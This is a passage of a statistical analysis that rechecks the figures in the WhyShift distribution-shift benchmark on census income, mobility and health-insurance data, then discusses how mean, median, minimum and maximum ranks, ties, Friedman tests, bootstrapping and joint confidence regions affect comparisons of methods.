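The evidence that Y|X-shifts are common rests partly on a count of 169 source-target pairs, which Liu and colleagues describe in two ways. In their introduction, they say these pairs have accuracy drops of more than 8 points, and they attribute 80 per cent of the drops mainly to Y|X-shift. Later they give the share as 87.2 per cent, and add that Y|X-shift causes over 60 per cent of the drop in 70.2 per cent of the 169 pairs. Namkoong repeats the version in the introduction. In the appendix, however, 169 is the number of all pairs in the featured settings except the artificial age shift: 50 each for income, mobility and health insurance, 13 for accidents, and 3 each for taxis and for the comparison of years.

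The appendix must be right. Liu and colleagues list how many pairs in each setting have drops of more than 5 points. The featured settings other than accidents have 92 such pairs, so the total would be at most 105 even if all 13 accident targets qualified. The number of pairs with drops above 8 points cannot exceed that total. Also, no whole number of pairs out of 169 gives 87.2 or 70.2 per cent. Both percentages would fit 47 pairs, with 41 above the lower threshold and 33 above the higher one. The figure of 80 per cent remains unexplained.

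The list also contains an error, as it gives 31 large drops for the accident models trained in California, which have only 13 targets. But it supports the broader claim for the census data. Across the 12 settings that compare states on income, mobility or health insurance, 283 pairs have drops of more than 5 points, and Y|X-shift causes most of the drop in 255 of them (90 per cent). X-shift dominates in both comparisons of years and for accident models from three of the four source states. How often Y|X-shift dominates therefore depends on the task and on whether the populations differ in place or time.

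The income models trained in California drop by more than 5 points on only 14 of the 50 targets in the list, so they usually transfer better than the featured example, Puerto Rico, would suggest.

### Fifty targets for Californian income models

To support their claim that rankings change, Liu and colleagues plot the methods' ranks state by state. Their tables give each method's accuracy in Puerto Rico, its average over all 50 targets and its lowest accuracy on any of them. The ranks below compare 21 methods on these scores. They exclude XGBoost because its published average, 72.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.4 across targets, is almost certainly a mistake. Group reweighting, which uses XGBoost as its base model, averages 77.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.2.

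| Method | California | Puerto Rico | Average of 50 targets | Worst of 50 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 21 | 1 | 19 | 5 |
| Logistic regression | 15= | 2= | 7= | 3 |
| χ²-DRO | 5= | 2= | 12 | 15 |
| Random forest | 10 | 4 | 1 | 1= |
| Group DRO | 2= | 6 | 3= | 1= |
| Group reweighting | 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| LightGBM | 5= | 9= | 7= | 9 |
| χ²-DORO | 15= | 13 | 2 | 13= |
| Neural network | 5= | 18 | 15 | 18 |
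| Outcome subsampling | 17 | 21 | 18 | 20= |

Threshold is the least accurate method in California and the most accurate in Puerto Rico, but only 19th on average. The random forest ranks tenth on the source but does well in all three target columns. Across all 21 methods, the ranking in California has a correlation of 0.58 with the ranking by average target accuracy. Source accuracy therefore gives some indication of how a method will do on a typical target, even though it was useless for predicting the order in Puerto Rico.

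These averages show that some pairs of methods change order between targets, even with the task and source held fixed. If one method beats another in Puerto Rico but has a lower average over all 50 targets, the second must beat the first in at least one other target. Of the 210 pairs, 63 reverse in this way. Other pairs may also reverse without it showing in the averages.

Most of these 63 reversals are small. Only 16 pairs have each method ahead by at least one percentage point on one of the two scores, and 13 of those pairs include Threshold. The ten best averages lie within 0.7 points of each other, so the tenth-placed method is almost as accurate on average as the first. In Puerto Rico, the first-placed method is 2.2 points ahead of the tenth and 8.7 ahead of the last. XGBoost's Californian accuracy is 81.4 per cent in the results for the featured targets and 82.0 in those for all 50,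 so the two sets of results probably do not come from exactly the same models.

### The average target and the worst one

When trained on South Dakota data, the two reweighting methods that balance the outcomes are the least accurate of the 22 methods in South Dakota itself, with 77.7 per cent for outcome reweighting and 74.8 for outcome subsampling. But they are the two most accurate on their worst target, with 73.2 and 72.5 per cent, compared with 70.5 for XGBoost. When trained on California data, they tie for last on the worst target, with 65.2 per cent.

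Differences in the share of high earners probably explain this. Balancing the outcomes makes a model predict high incomes more often, and the effect is larger in South Dakota than in California because high earners are rarer in South Dakota. This makes a model trained in South Dakota better suited to richer states, but makes one trained in California wrongly predict high incomes even more often in Puerto Rico. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because the published results do not identify the worst target for each method.

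A method that has high accuracy on the worst target can have low average accuracy. For health insurance models trained in Nebraska, outcome subsampling has by far the best accuracy on the worst target, at 64.5 per cent, while the runner-up has 57.1. But its average over 50 targets is 71.5 per cent, 20th out of 22, and XGBoost has 76.3. Namkoong describes a similar result for health insurance. When he and his colleagues trained XGBoost and LightGBM on the worst-case distribution found by a DRO method, accuracy improved on the worst of 50 states but fell sharply over all the targets.

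Liu and colleagues also conclude that DRO, averaged over targets, is no better than its ordinary counterpart. Their five DRO methods use neural networks, so the fair comparison is with the plain neural network. The tables for income and health insurance allow 40 such comparisons, five for each of eight source states. The DRO method has the higher average in 6, ties in 1 and loses in 33. Five of the six wins come from the Californian income data, where all five DRO methods beat the plain network by 0.3 to 1.4 points, so a researcher who had used only that source would have reached the opposite conclusion.

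### Puerto Rico's rare high earners

The Puerto Rican accuracies are hard to interpret because a rule that always predicts a low income would beat the best of the trained methods by 15.8 points. This comparison assumes that the test sample has roughly the same shares of high and low earners as the target population. It should, because Liu and colleagues describe drawing the test records at random from the target and mention no rebalancing.

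The published macro-F1 scores support the same conclusion. Across the 50 targets, XGBoost's lowest accuracy is 72.2 per cent and its lowest macro-F1 is 0.602. Suppose that both scores come from the same model in Puerto Rico, where 10.6 per cent are high earners. A model would get these scores if it found about 81 per cent of the high earners and wrongly predicted a high income for about 29 per cent of everyone else. In a balanced sample, a model with the same accuracy could not have a macro-F1 below about 0.70.

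On these assumptions, XGBoost predicts a high income for about a third of Puerto Ricans, more than three times the true share, and false positives account for nearly 26 of its 28 percentage points of error. A method's accuracy ranking in Puerto Rico then depends mostly on how few false positives it produces. This fits the results, in which the two methods that balance the outcomes rank last.

The same calculation casts doubt on Threshold's first place. Its lowest accuracy is 71.8 per cent and its lowest macro-F1 is 0.548, which would mean that it identifies only about half of the high earners and wrongly labels about 26 per cent of the others as high earners. It ranks 21st of the 22 methods on lowest macro-F1. On the same measure, CVaR-DORO ranks 19th, down from 5th for accuracy in Puerto Rico, and a method that draws equal numbers of men and women ranks 4th, up from 15th. The constant rule,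 with a macro-F1 of 0.47, would rank below all 22 methods.

Logistic regression and the random forest are near the top on both scores, ranking first and second by their lowest macro-F1 across targets. Logistic regression and XGBoost also switch order under both scores. On macro-F1, logistic regression trails XGBoost in California, 0.804 to 0.814, but leads slightly on the worst target, 0.610 to 0.602.

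Liu and colleagues measure how far a source-trained model falls short of the best possible on the target using *relative regret*, which is the model's error rate on the target divided by the lowest error rate that any model of the same class could reach there, minus one. They found small values in common tabular benchmarks when they trained on the largest demographic group and tested on the smallest, such as white men and non-white women in the Adult income data. XGBoost trained on the Californian data has an average error of 28.3 per cent in Puerto Rico, compared with 10.6 per cent for the constant rule. XGBoost can represent a constant rule, so its relative regret is at least 167 per cent. All 22 methods predict Puerto Rican incomes poorly when trained on the Californian data.

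Hawaii probably has the same problem. Seven of the methods trained on mobility data from New York, including logistic regression, the neural network and χ²-DRO, have the same average accuracy over 50 targets (72.7 per cent) and the same standard deviation (3.6 points). Such different methods would be unlikely to agree so closely unless most of them predicted the more common outcome for almost everyone. Logistic regression has an average macro-F1 of 0.427, and a rule that always predicted the same outcome with 72.7 per cent accuracy would have about 0.42.

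The five DRO methods trained in Mississippi all reach between 78.3 and 78.6 per cent accuracy in Hawaii, about 7 points more than XGBoost, and one of the DORO methods has a standard deviation of 0.0 over its ten models. Their higher accuracy may therefore come mostly from rarely predicting the less common outcome. Over all 50 targets, each of the five has a lower average macro-F1 than XGBoost (0.500 to 0.565, compared with 0.586), so the accuracy in Hawaii alone would overstate the evidence for DRO.

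### Later versions of the study

The study has grown since 2023 and changed its title. The November 2024 version of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers five datasets and 60,000 configurations, with a narrower focus on DRO and methods for imbalanced data. The August 2025 revision covers eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. It has more than twice as many methods as the original but only three more pairs than the original 169, so it broadens the comparison of methods much more than the range of targets.

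Both versions conclude that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. In the 2024 version, Liu and colleagues add that the performance of robust methods varies considerably with the type of shift, and that the base model and tuning matter more than the ambiguity set or its radius. In the original tables, DRO already lost 33 of 40 comparisons to a plain neural network. A method that is no better overall can still be the right choice for a particular target. In the same tables, for example, Group DRO ties for the best worst-target accuracy among the Californian income models.

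## Minimum, maximum, mean and median rank

Testing 22 methods on 50 targets produces 1,100 ranks, so researchers usually summarise each method's ranks across the targets. The *minimum rank* is a method's best rank on any target, and the *maximum rank* is its worst. The *mean rank* is the sum of its ranks divided by the number of targets. The *median rank* is the middle of its ordered ranks, or the average of the middle two if the number of targets is even.

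Even in a small table, these statistics can favour different methods:

| Method | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 | Minimum | Maximum | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3.0 | 3 |

A has the best median rank, while B has the best mean and maximum ranks. B has the worst minimum rank because it is the only method that does not come first for any target population.

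A low minimum shows that a method did well on at least one target, which may be a reason to keep it on a shortlist. The maximum matters to someone who doesn't know the target in advance and wants to avoid a method that could rank near the bottom. The median describes a typical target, since the method ranks at least that well on half or more of them, but it doesn't reflect how badly the method does on the rest. If A had come last among 22 methods on targets 4 and 5, its median would still be 1.

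The mean rank counts defeats. If $w_{ji}$ is the share of targets on which method $j$ beats method $i$, and there are no ties, then

$$\bar R_i = 1+\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ji}.$$

A loses to each of the other three methods on two out of five targets, so an average of $3\times 0.4=1.2$ methods rank ahead of it, and its mean rank is $1+1.2=2.2$.

If one method beats another on every target, its minimum, maximum, mean and median rank cannot be worse than the other's, whatever other methods are in the table. This is a useful check on published results. *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017) describes how a researcher noticed that one predictor of software defects had a higher mean score than another but a lower rank score. The first predictor was ahead on all three products in the dataset, and the mistake was in the code for a test on mean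 ranks.

### Ties

A common rule gives tied methods the average of the places they share. In *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023) write a method's rank as 1, plus the number of methods that beat it, plus half the number that tie with it. Logistic regression and χ²-DRO, which tie for second place in Puerto Rico, would each get 2.5. Under this rule, the ranks of $m$ methods on a target always average $(m+1)/2$.

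The alternative is to give every tied method the best of the shared places, as sports tables do. This choice can change a method's minimum rank a lot. Suppose seven methods all predict the more common outcome for everybody in a target, and no other method beats them. They all have rank 4 under the averaging rule and rank 1 under the sports-table rule. Some of the methods Liu and colleagues tested on residential mobility probably come close to this.

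### How other methods affect a comparison

Without C and D, A's ranks in the example become 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and B's become 2, 2, 2, 1, 1. The means are now 1.4 for A and 1.6 for B, so A has overtaken B even though no score has changed. In the formula for the mean rank, A gets an advantage of 0.2 from beating B on three targets and losing on two. C and D each beat A on two targets but B on only one, so including them raises A's mean rank by 0.4 more than B's. Removing them also eliminates B's advantage in maximum rank, since both methods now have a maximum of 2.

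Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, argue that this dependence makes mean ranks unsuitable for testing whether two methods differ. They criticise a widely used test that counts the difference between two methods as significant when the gap between their mean ranks reaches a threshold of

$$z^*\sqrt{\frac{m(m+1)}{6n}},$$

where $m$ is the number of methods, $n$ is the number of datasets and $z^*$ is a constant that depends on the permitted error rate. Other methods affect the gap through the ranks and the threshold through $m$.

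In their first example, one method is 50 per cent accurate on ten datasets and 80 per cent accurate on ten others, while a second method has the opposite results, so the two are even. Adding three more methods makes their mean ranks 4.0 and 2.5, a gap of 1.5 that exceeds the threshold of about 1.4. This happens because the added methods rank between the two more often when the second is ahead.

Extra methods can also hide a real difference. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 20 datasets on which one method was usually better than another. A *sign test*, which counts how often each method wins, detected the difference 94 per cent of the time. With three far better methods in the pool, the mean-rank test detected it only 4.6 per cent of the time. Adding these methods left the gap in mean rank unchanged but multiplied the threshold by $\sqrt5$.

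They found the same instability with real classifiers on 54 datasets. Whether naive Bayes differed significantly from a more elaborate version of it depended on which two of five other classifiers were in the comparison. The difference was significant for seven of the ten possible pairs.

A researcher could exploit this, even unintentionally, by entering weaker variants of a new method. Suppose that the new method and a rival each win on half the targets, and that three variants always rank just below the new method. The new method then ranks first or second, with a mean rank of 1.5, while the rival ranks first or fifth, with a mean rank of 3. The rival would have to win on more than four fifths of the targets to get the better mean rank.

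### Alternatives to mean ranks

Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing two methods with a test that uses only their results, either the sign test or the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which also ranks the differences between them by size. They advise researchers who test many pairs to use a stricter significance threshold, because more tests mean more false positives.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues agree about mean ranks but object to the stricter threshold. The popular Holm correction sorts the p-values of all pairs and applies a different threshold to each, so whether one pair differs significantly still depends on the other pairs. They took four methods for classifying time series and added each of the 3,876 possible sets of four more from a collection of 19. Across these sets, the original four methods showed four different patterns of significant differences. They therefore prefer to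 order methods by mean score and to report, for each pair, the mean difference, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected p-value.

These statistics stay the same whichever other methods are present, but readers who treat the p-values as tests will get more false positives. Among 22 methods there are 231 pairs, and about 12 of them would pass a 5 per cent threshold by chance if no two methods differed. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues suggest reading the p-value as a description of how strongly two sets of results differ, and not as a prediction about new data.

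Another alternative is the Bradley-Terry model used in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022). It gives each method a strength $w$, and the probability that method $i$ beats method $j$ is $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$. Wainer tested how much the pool matters by estimating these probabilities for random trios of methods, first on their own and then together with 13 others. The average change over 40 repetitions was only 0.006, and half of the changes lay between −0.02 and 0.03. However, there was less uncertainty about which method was better when all 16 were included.

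Two close methods can swap places even when average changes are small. If every method runs on every target and there are no ties, the model orders methods by total wins, which gives the same order as mean rank. In the example with A, B, C and D, A wins 9 of its 15 comparisons and B wins 10, so the model would also rank B first. Without C and D, both the model and the mean rank would put A first.

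In *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums*, Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues (2017) instead refined the tests on ranks by replacing the usual large-sample approximations with an exact calculation. For 11 methods ranked on four performance indicators, the exact calculation gave four significantly different pairs, compared with one for the normal approximation. The exact p-values are more accurate, but they still depend on which methods are in the pool.

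Direct comparison is the better guide for choosing between A and B, because C and D are irrelevant if nobody intends to use them. But direct comparisons do not always produce a consistent ranking. If three methods rank XYZ, YZX and ZXY on three targets, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two of the three targets. The mean rank avoids such cycles and fairly describes a method's position in a fixed list of methods.

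### What random rankings look like

Suppose that 22 methods are equally good, and that every order is equally likely on each of 50 independent targets. A given method fails to come first on one target with probability 21/22, so it comes first at least once with probability

$$1-\left(\frac{21}{22}\right)^{50}\approx 0.90.$$

It also has a 90 per cent chance of coming last at least once, and an 81 per cent chance of doing both. On average, about 20 of the 22 methods would come first on at least one target. A minimum rank of 1 and a maximum of 22 are therefore poor evidence that a method suits some targets and not others.

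The range between a method's minimum and maximum rank tends to widen as targets are added, because a new target can lower the minimum or raise the maximum but cannot narrow the range. With five targets, the chance of coming first at least once would be only 21 per cent. Comparing minimum or maximum ranks between two benchmarks is misleading if one has many more targets.

The mean rank is more informative than the minimum or maximum. The mean of 50 random ranks has an expected value of 11.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.9, since a single random rank has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(22^2-1)/12}\approx 6.3$. The median has a standard deviation of about 1.5. A method chosen in advance would be very unlikely to get a mean rank of 6 by chance. A method singled out because it came top should instead be compared with the best of 22 random means, which is typically just under 10.

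This baseline treats the methods as interchangeable, but the methods in WhyShift are not, because many of them are variants of XGBoost. When many methods score almost the same, a method unlike them tends to beat nearly all of them on some targets and lose to nearly all of them on others. Its ranks will then vary widely even if its scores are always close to theirs.

### The size of the gaps

A lead of 0.1 percentage points affects a rank as much as a lead of ten points. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues give the example of a method that has a 90 per cent chance of losing to another by a trivial amount and a 10 per cent chance of beating it by a large one. Many people would choose the first method, but its mean rank would be much worse than the other's.

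The accuracies below, in per cent, produce the ranks in the first table with either version of A. The first version wins narrowly and loses heavily, while the second wins by more and loses by less. The last column gives each method's largest regret on any target. Where it has two values, the second applies to the second version of A.

| Method | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 | Mean | Lowest | Largest regret |
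|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, narrow wins | 81 | 76 | 83 | 60 | 57 | 71.4 | 57 | 11 |
| A, wide wins | 86 | 81 | 88 | 68 | 65 | 77.6 | 65 | 3 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 82 | 70 | 67 | 74.8 | 67 | 1 or 6 |
| C | 79 | 73 | 81 | 71 | 66 | 74.0 | 66 | 3 or 8 |
| D | 78 | 74 | 80 | 69 | 68 | 73.8 | 68 | 3 or 8 |

With narrow wins, A has the lowest mean accuracy of the four methods, 3.4 points behind B. With wide wins, it has the highest, 2.8 points ahead of B. No summary based only on ranks could distinguish these cases. Removing C and D would not affect either gap, because each method's mean accuracy depends only on its own results.

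The mean also has drawbacks. Wainer points out that some scores cannot sensibly be averaged across tasks, such as an error of 30,000 dollars in predicting house prices and an error of 3.3 in predicting the quality of wine. Even with accuracy, going from 96 to 98 per cent halves the error, while going from 76 to 78 per cent reduces it by only a twelfth. This objection is weaker when all targets share a task and a score, as they do for the Californian income models. But the average over 50 targets still gives South Dakota the same weight as Texas, which may not suit the intended use.

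D has the highest worst-target accuracy of the four methods, although it has the worst mean rank. Target 5 is the hardest for every method, so this comparison depends only on accuracy there. Regret accounts for a target's difficulty by measuring how far a method is behind the best one on that target. When A's wins are wide, A has the lowest accuracy on target 5 but the smallest maximum regret, because the best method there is only three points ahead. If they are narrow, B has the smallest maximum regret.

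Average regret always ranks methods in the same order as mean accuracy, because every method's score is subtracted from the same set of best scores. The order by largest regret can change with the pool of methods. Suppose one method scores 60 and 70 per cent on two targets, and another scores 62 and 65. Their largest regrets are 2 and 5 points. If a third method that scores 70 on both targets joins the pool, the first two methods' largest regrets become 10 and 8, and their order reverses.

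Quantiles across targets are less sensitive to a single bad result than the worst-target score is. With 50 targets, a researcher could report the accuracy that each method reaches on at least 45 of them. The worst-target score can never rise as targets are added, while a quantile stabilises if the new targets resemble the old ones. In the example, comparing each method's second-lowest score would favour C, at 71 per cent. Each of the four methods is therefore best by at least one reasonable summary.

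Researchers who prefer ranks can treat tiny gaps as ties. On one of Wainer's datasets, LightGBM was 52.5 per cent accurate and XGBoost 52.4, and each was ahead in two of the four rounds of testing. A plain ranking counts this as a win for LightGBM. Wainer suggests declaring a tie if the gap is smaller than about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the results across rounds.

### Rank summaries in current tabular benchmarks

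Recent benchmarks of tabular methods often report both ranks and scores rescaled within each dataset. *MultiTab* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 methods on 196 datasets. On each split of each dataset, it sets the lowest error to 0 and the highest to 1, places the other errors proportionally between them, and averages the results. It reports average ranks as a secondary measure.

This *normalised error* preserves some information about gaps, but the worst method on each dataset determines the scale. On the accuracies above, A with narrow wins would average 0.40, second to B's 0.24 and ahead of C and D, although A has the lowest mean accuracy of the four. A's 11-point deficit on target 5 counts as 1, and so does D's three-point deficit on target 1. Adding a very poor method to the pool would shrink all the other differences.

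Lee and colleagues criticise TabZilla, a 2023 benchmark by McElfresh and colleagues, for using ranks to reduce complex behaviour to single numbers. They report that no method dominated across its 176 datasets. With that many datasets, most methods could easily win at least once. If MultiTab's 13 methods were ranked at random on each of its 196 datasets, every method would almost certainly come first at least once.

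To address the problem of averages, MultiTab splits the datasets into 24 overlapping categories, such as those with fewer than 1,000 records or with strongly correlated features. Within each category, it highlights every method statistically comparable to the best. ModernNCA, a neural network that relies on similarities between records, has the lowest normalised error overall, but the best method varies between categories. Because Lee and colleagues train the methods afresh on each dataset, this variation reflects differences between prediction problems as well as between populations.

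### Agreement between whole rankings

The four rank statistics describe one method at a time. *Kendall's tau* measures how similarly two targets rank the whole list. If $c$ pairs of methods are in the same order on both targets and $d$ pairs are in opposite orders, then

$$\tau=\frac{c-d}{m(m-1)/2}.$$

Tau is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the share of pairs that reverse is $(1-\tau)/2$, so tau is a natural measure of rank reversals. Versions such as tau-b adjust the denominator for ties.

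In the example, the rankings for targets 1 and 2 differ only in the order of C and D, so five of the six pairs agree and tau is 0.67. Between targets 1 and 5, only B and C keep their order, so tau is −0.67. Because 63 of the 210 pairs reverse in the Californian income results, tau between the Puerto Rican ranking and the ranking by average accuracy is at most 0.40.

*Kendall's W* extends the idea to any number of targets. If $R_i$ is the sum of method $i$'s ranks over $n$ targets, then

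$$W=\frac{12}{n^2(m^3-m)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(R_i-\frac{n(m+1)}{2}\right)^2.$$

The bracket is the difference between a method's rank sum and the sum it would have if all methods did equally well. W is 1 if all targets produce the same ranking and 0 if all rank sums are equal. In the example, the rank sums are 11, 10, 14 and 15, compared with an expected 12.5, so W is 0.136. Random rankings give an average W of $1/n$, which is 0.2 for five targets, so the rankings in the example agree slightly less than random ones do on average.

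W can be low because rankings vary randomly across targets or because groups of targets have opposite rankings. If the order on each of 50 targets were random, W would be about 0.02. If 25 targets had one order and the other 25 had exactly the reverse, W would be 0, even though a researcher who knew which group a target belonged to could predict its ranking perfectly. Calculating tau for every pair of targets would separate the two cases, because the second would produce only values of 1 and −1. The example is closer to the second case, since the rankings on targets 1 to 3 are similar and A ranks first on all three but last on targets 4 and 5.

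### The Friedman test and shared training data

The *Friedman test* uses the same rank sums to judge whether some methods rank consistently higher than others. Its null hypothesis implies that all $m!$ orders of the methods are equally likely on each target. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2_F=n(m-1)W,$$

and for a large table it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. *On the evaluation of outlier detection and one-class classification* gives a rule of thumb of more than ten datasets and more than five methods, and recommends special tables for smaller comparisons. The example has a value of 2.04, far below the approximate 5 per cent threshold of 7.8.

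Researchers follow a significant result with pairwise tests because it does not identify which methods differ. The methods may not be interchangeable even if the result is insignificant. If the methods ranked in one order on 25 targets and in the reverse order on another 25, the statistic would be 0, although the choice of method would matter on every target.

The test also assumes that the rankings on different targets are independent, although scores on the same target may be related, as Eisinga and colleagues explain. Researchers often apply the test where this assumption is doubtful. When reviewers questioned it for their own example, in which the four indicators described the same methods on the same data, Eisinga and colleagues replied that the ranks were indeed strongly related. *Neurophysiological Characterization of ADHD in Children Using EEG Signals* treats the validation folds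 of one dataset as separate blocks, although models tested on different folds usually share much of their training data.

A benchmark with one source and many targets violates the independence assumption more directly, because the same models, trained for example on Californian records, make the predictions for every state. If the training sample happened to suit a method, that method's rank may improve on all 50 targets. Similarity between the target states would add to the dependence.

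Even weak dependence between targets can make a method's mean rank much more variable. Suppose 22 methods are equally good on average over many possible training samples, but using the same sample for every target creates an average correlation of 0.2 between the targets' rankings. The variance of a method's mean rank over 50 targets is then $1+49\times0.2=10.8$ times as large as under independence, and its standard deviation rises from 0.9 to about 2.9. The 50 targets provide only about as much information about the mean rank as five independent targets. The Friedman statistic would average about 227 instead of 21, far above the 5 per cent threshold of 32.7.

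Such a result could show that these 22 trained models differ on these targets, but it would provide little evidence of how the methods would rank after training on another Californian sample. To test that, researchers would have to train every method on several independently drawn samples, because adding more target states would not make up for having only one training sample.

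## Sampling error, tuning and base model as other causes of reordering

Two methods can appear in opposite orders on two targets for reasons that have nothing to do with how the populations differ. To separate the reasons, write the score of method $i$ on target $t$ as

$$a_{it}=\mu_t+\alpha_i+\gamma_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is how easy target $t$ is for methods in general, $\alpha_i$ is the general quality of method $i$, $\gamma_{it}$ is the method's additional advantage or disadvantage on that target, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is chance error. Only $\gamma_{it}$ and $\varepsilon_{it}$ can reverse the order of two methods between targets, because $\mu_t$ is the same for every method and $\alpha_i$ is the same on every target.

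A row labelled "χ²-DRO" in a benchmark table describes a robust objective, a neural network and a rule for choosing settings, and any of the three could be responsible for a reversal. The reversal may therefore not be due to distributional robustness, even though the method is named after it, and not every reversal is a $\gamma_{it}$.

### Chance in the test sample

If a model's true accuracy on a target is $p$, its accuracy on $n$ randomly drawn records has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 75 per cent accuracy and 4,000 records, this is about 0.7 percentage points.

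A comparison of two models is more precise than this suggests, because both models face the same records. As before, only the records on which they disagree affect the gap, each adding or subtracting 1. With a disagreement rate of $\rho$ and a true accuracy gap of $\Delta$, the standard error of the measured gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho-\Delta^2}{n}}.$$

The table gives this standard error in percentage points for small gaps. A 95 per cent interval extends about two standard errors on each side.

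| Test records | Models disagree on 2% | On 10% | On 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 8,000 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

With 4,000 records and 10 per cent disagreement, a measured gap of less than a point does not establish which model is better. In the earlier two-region example, $g$ led by 0.8 points after the X-shift. A measured lead of that size would need about 6,000 records for its 95 per cent interval to exclude zero.

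Small leads therefore produce many false reversals. Suppose one method is truly 0.3 points better on each of two targets, and the measured lead has a standard error of 0.5 points with 4,000 records per target. The measured order will differ between the targets about 40 per cent of the time. With 20,000 records per target, this falls to 16 per cent. If the true lead is a full point, it is under 5 per cent with 4,000 records.

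Test-sample error cannot explain the best-known reversal in WhyShift. XGBoost leads logistic regression by 0.9 points in California and trails it by 1.5 in Puerto Rico. With 20,000 test records and 10 per cent disagreement between the two models, both gaps are at least four standard errors from zero. Test-sample error could explain some of the other reversals, because in most of those between Puerto Rico and the 50-target average, the lead is less than one point on at least one of the two scores.

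### Resampling the ranks

A *paired bootstrap* shows how this uncertainty affects the ranks. The researcher draws $n$ records with replacement from the target's test sample, scores every method on those records, and ranks the methods. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a distribution of ranks for each method. All methods must share the same draw because, with separate draws, one could rank higher just by getting easier records.

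The bootstrap shows how fragile an observed ranking is, but a method that ranks first in 40 per cent of draws doesn't necessarily have a 40 per cent chance of being the best. Every draw comes from the same original sample, so a method that came first by luck in that sample will also come first in many of the draws. If 22 methods were equally good, the one that came first in the sample would rank first in far more than one draw in 22.

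It also takes the trained models as given. Training has its own randomness, such as the starting values of a neural network and the order in which it sees the records. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this matters much more for some methods than for others. In Puerto Rico, the standard deviation over a method's ten models is 0.2 points for logistic regression, 0.6 for XGBoost, 2.5 for the neural network and 10.2 for χ²-DORO. (As noted earlier, the ten may be different configurations rather than repeated runs.)

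One failed model could produce that last figure. If nine χ²-DORO models were 74.4 per cent accurate and the tenth 40.4, the mean would be 71.0 and the standard deviation 10.2, as published. That one model would then explain the method's middling rank, since the other nine would each beat every other method's average. This is only one possibility, but Liu and colleagues do mention training failures in which a search step in χ²-DRO did not converge, which led them to cap the number of iterations.

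Logistic regression and χ²-DRO tie at 73.2 per cent, but the χ²-DRO models have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so someone who trained one model of each kind could easily find either method two points ahead. Researchers can deal with this by training each method with several seeds and reporting the spread. When two methods share a source of randomness, such as the draw of training records, using the same draw for both makes the comparison more precise.

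### A confidence region for the whole ranking

Statisticians have met the same problem when ranking places. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimated Ranking of All States*, a research product released for discussion, uses survey estimates to rank the states on topics such as divorce rates. It also shows a 90 per cent *joint confidence region*, a set of rankings that the data do not rule out, using a method from a 2020 paper by Klein, Wright and Wieczorek.

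It starts from a confidence interval $[L_i,U_i]$ for each state, with the intervals wide enough that all of them contain the true values at the same time with at least 90 per cent probability. If one state's interval lies entirely above another's, the first state must rank higher. With $m$ states, the rank $r_i$ of state $i$ then satisfies

$$1+\#\{j:L_j>U_i\}\ \le\ r_i\ \le\ m-\#\{j:U_j<L_i\},$$

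where $\#$ counts the states that meet the condition. Whenever all the intervals are right, all the rank ranges are right too, so the 90 per cent covers the entire ranking and not just one state's place in it.

The same construction works for methods on a target. Unlike the states, which have separate survey samples, the methods share their test records, so a researcher can improve the construction by using intervals for the gaps between methods instead of for each accuracy. The table shows the results of both versions for the 22 published accuracies in Puerto Rico. The calculations treat each accuracy as that of a single model, assume that any two models disagree on 10 per cent of records, and divide the permitted 10 per cent error equally among the intervals.

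| Test records | Intervals for | Threshold (estimated rank 1) | Random forest (4) | Outcome subsampling (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Each accuracy | 1–18 | 1–19 | 19–22 |
| 4,000 | Each gap | 1–6 | 1–13 | 21–22 |
| 20,000 | Each accuracy | 1–6 | 1–13 | 21–22 |
| 20,000 | Each gap | 1–4 | 1–5 | 22 |

Using gaps between pairs of methods helps here about as much as collecting five times as many records, even though it requires 231 intervals instead of 22. The 4,000 records were enough to show that outcome subsampling is near the bottom, but not to identify the best method. These ranges leave out randomness in training, which would widen them most for the DRO methods.

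### Tuning can change the order on a single target

Liu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a configuration for models trained in California and used in Puerto Rico. Three use only Californian data and select the configuration with the highest average accuracy, the smallest difference between subgroups, or the highest accuracy on the worst subgroup. The fourth, oracle validation, uses data from Puerto Rico.

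The three Californian validation rules gave similar results. Oracle validation clearly improved the DRO methods and the tree ensembles but did little for the methods that reweight or subsample the data. The ranking of methods in Puerto Rico therefore depends partly on the validation rule, even when the source, the target and the list of methods stay the same.

It makes sense that the rules based on subgroups did not help, because Californian data cannot show how $P(Y|X)$ differs in Puerto Rico.

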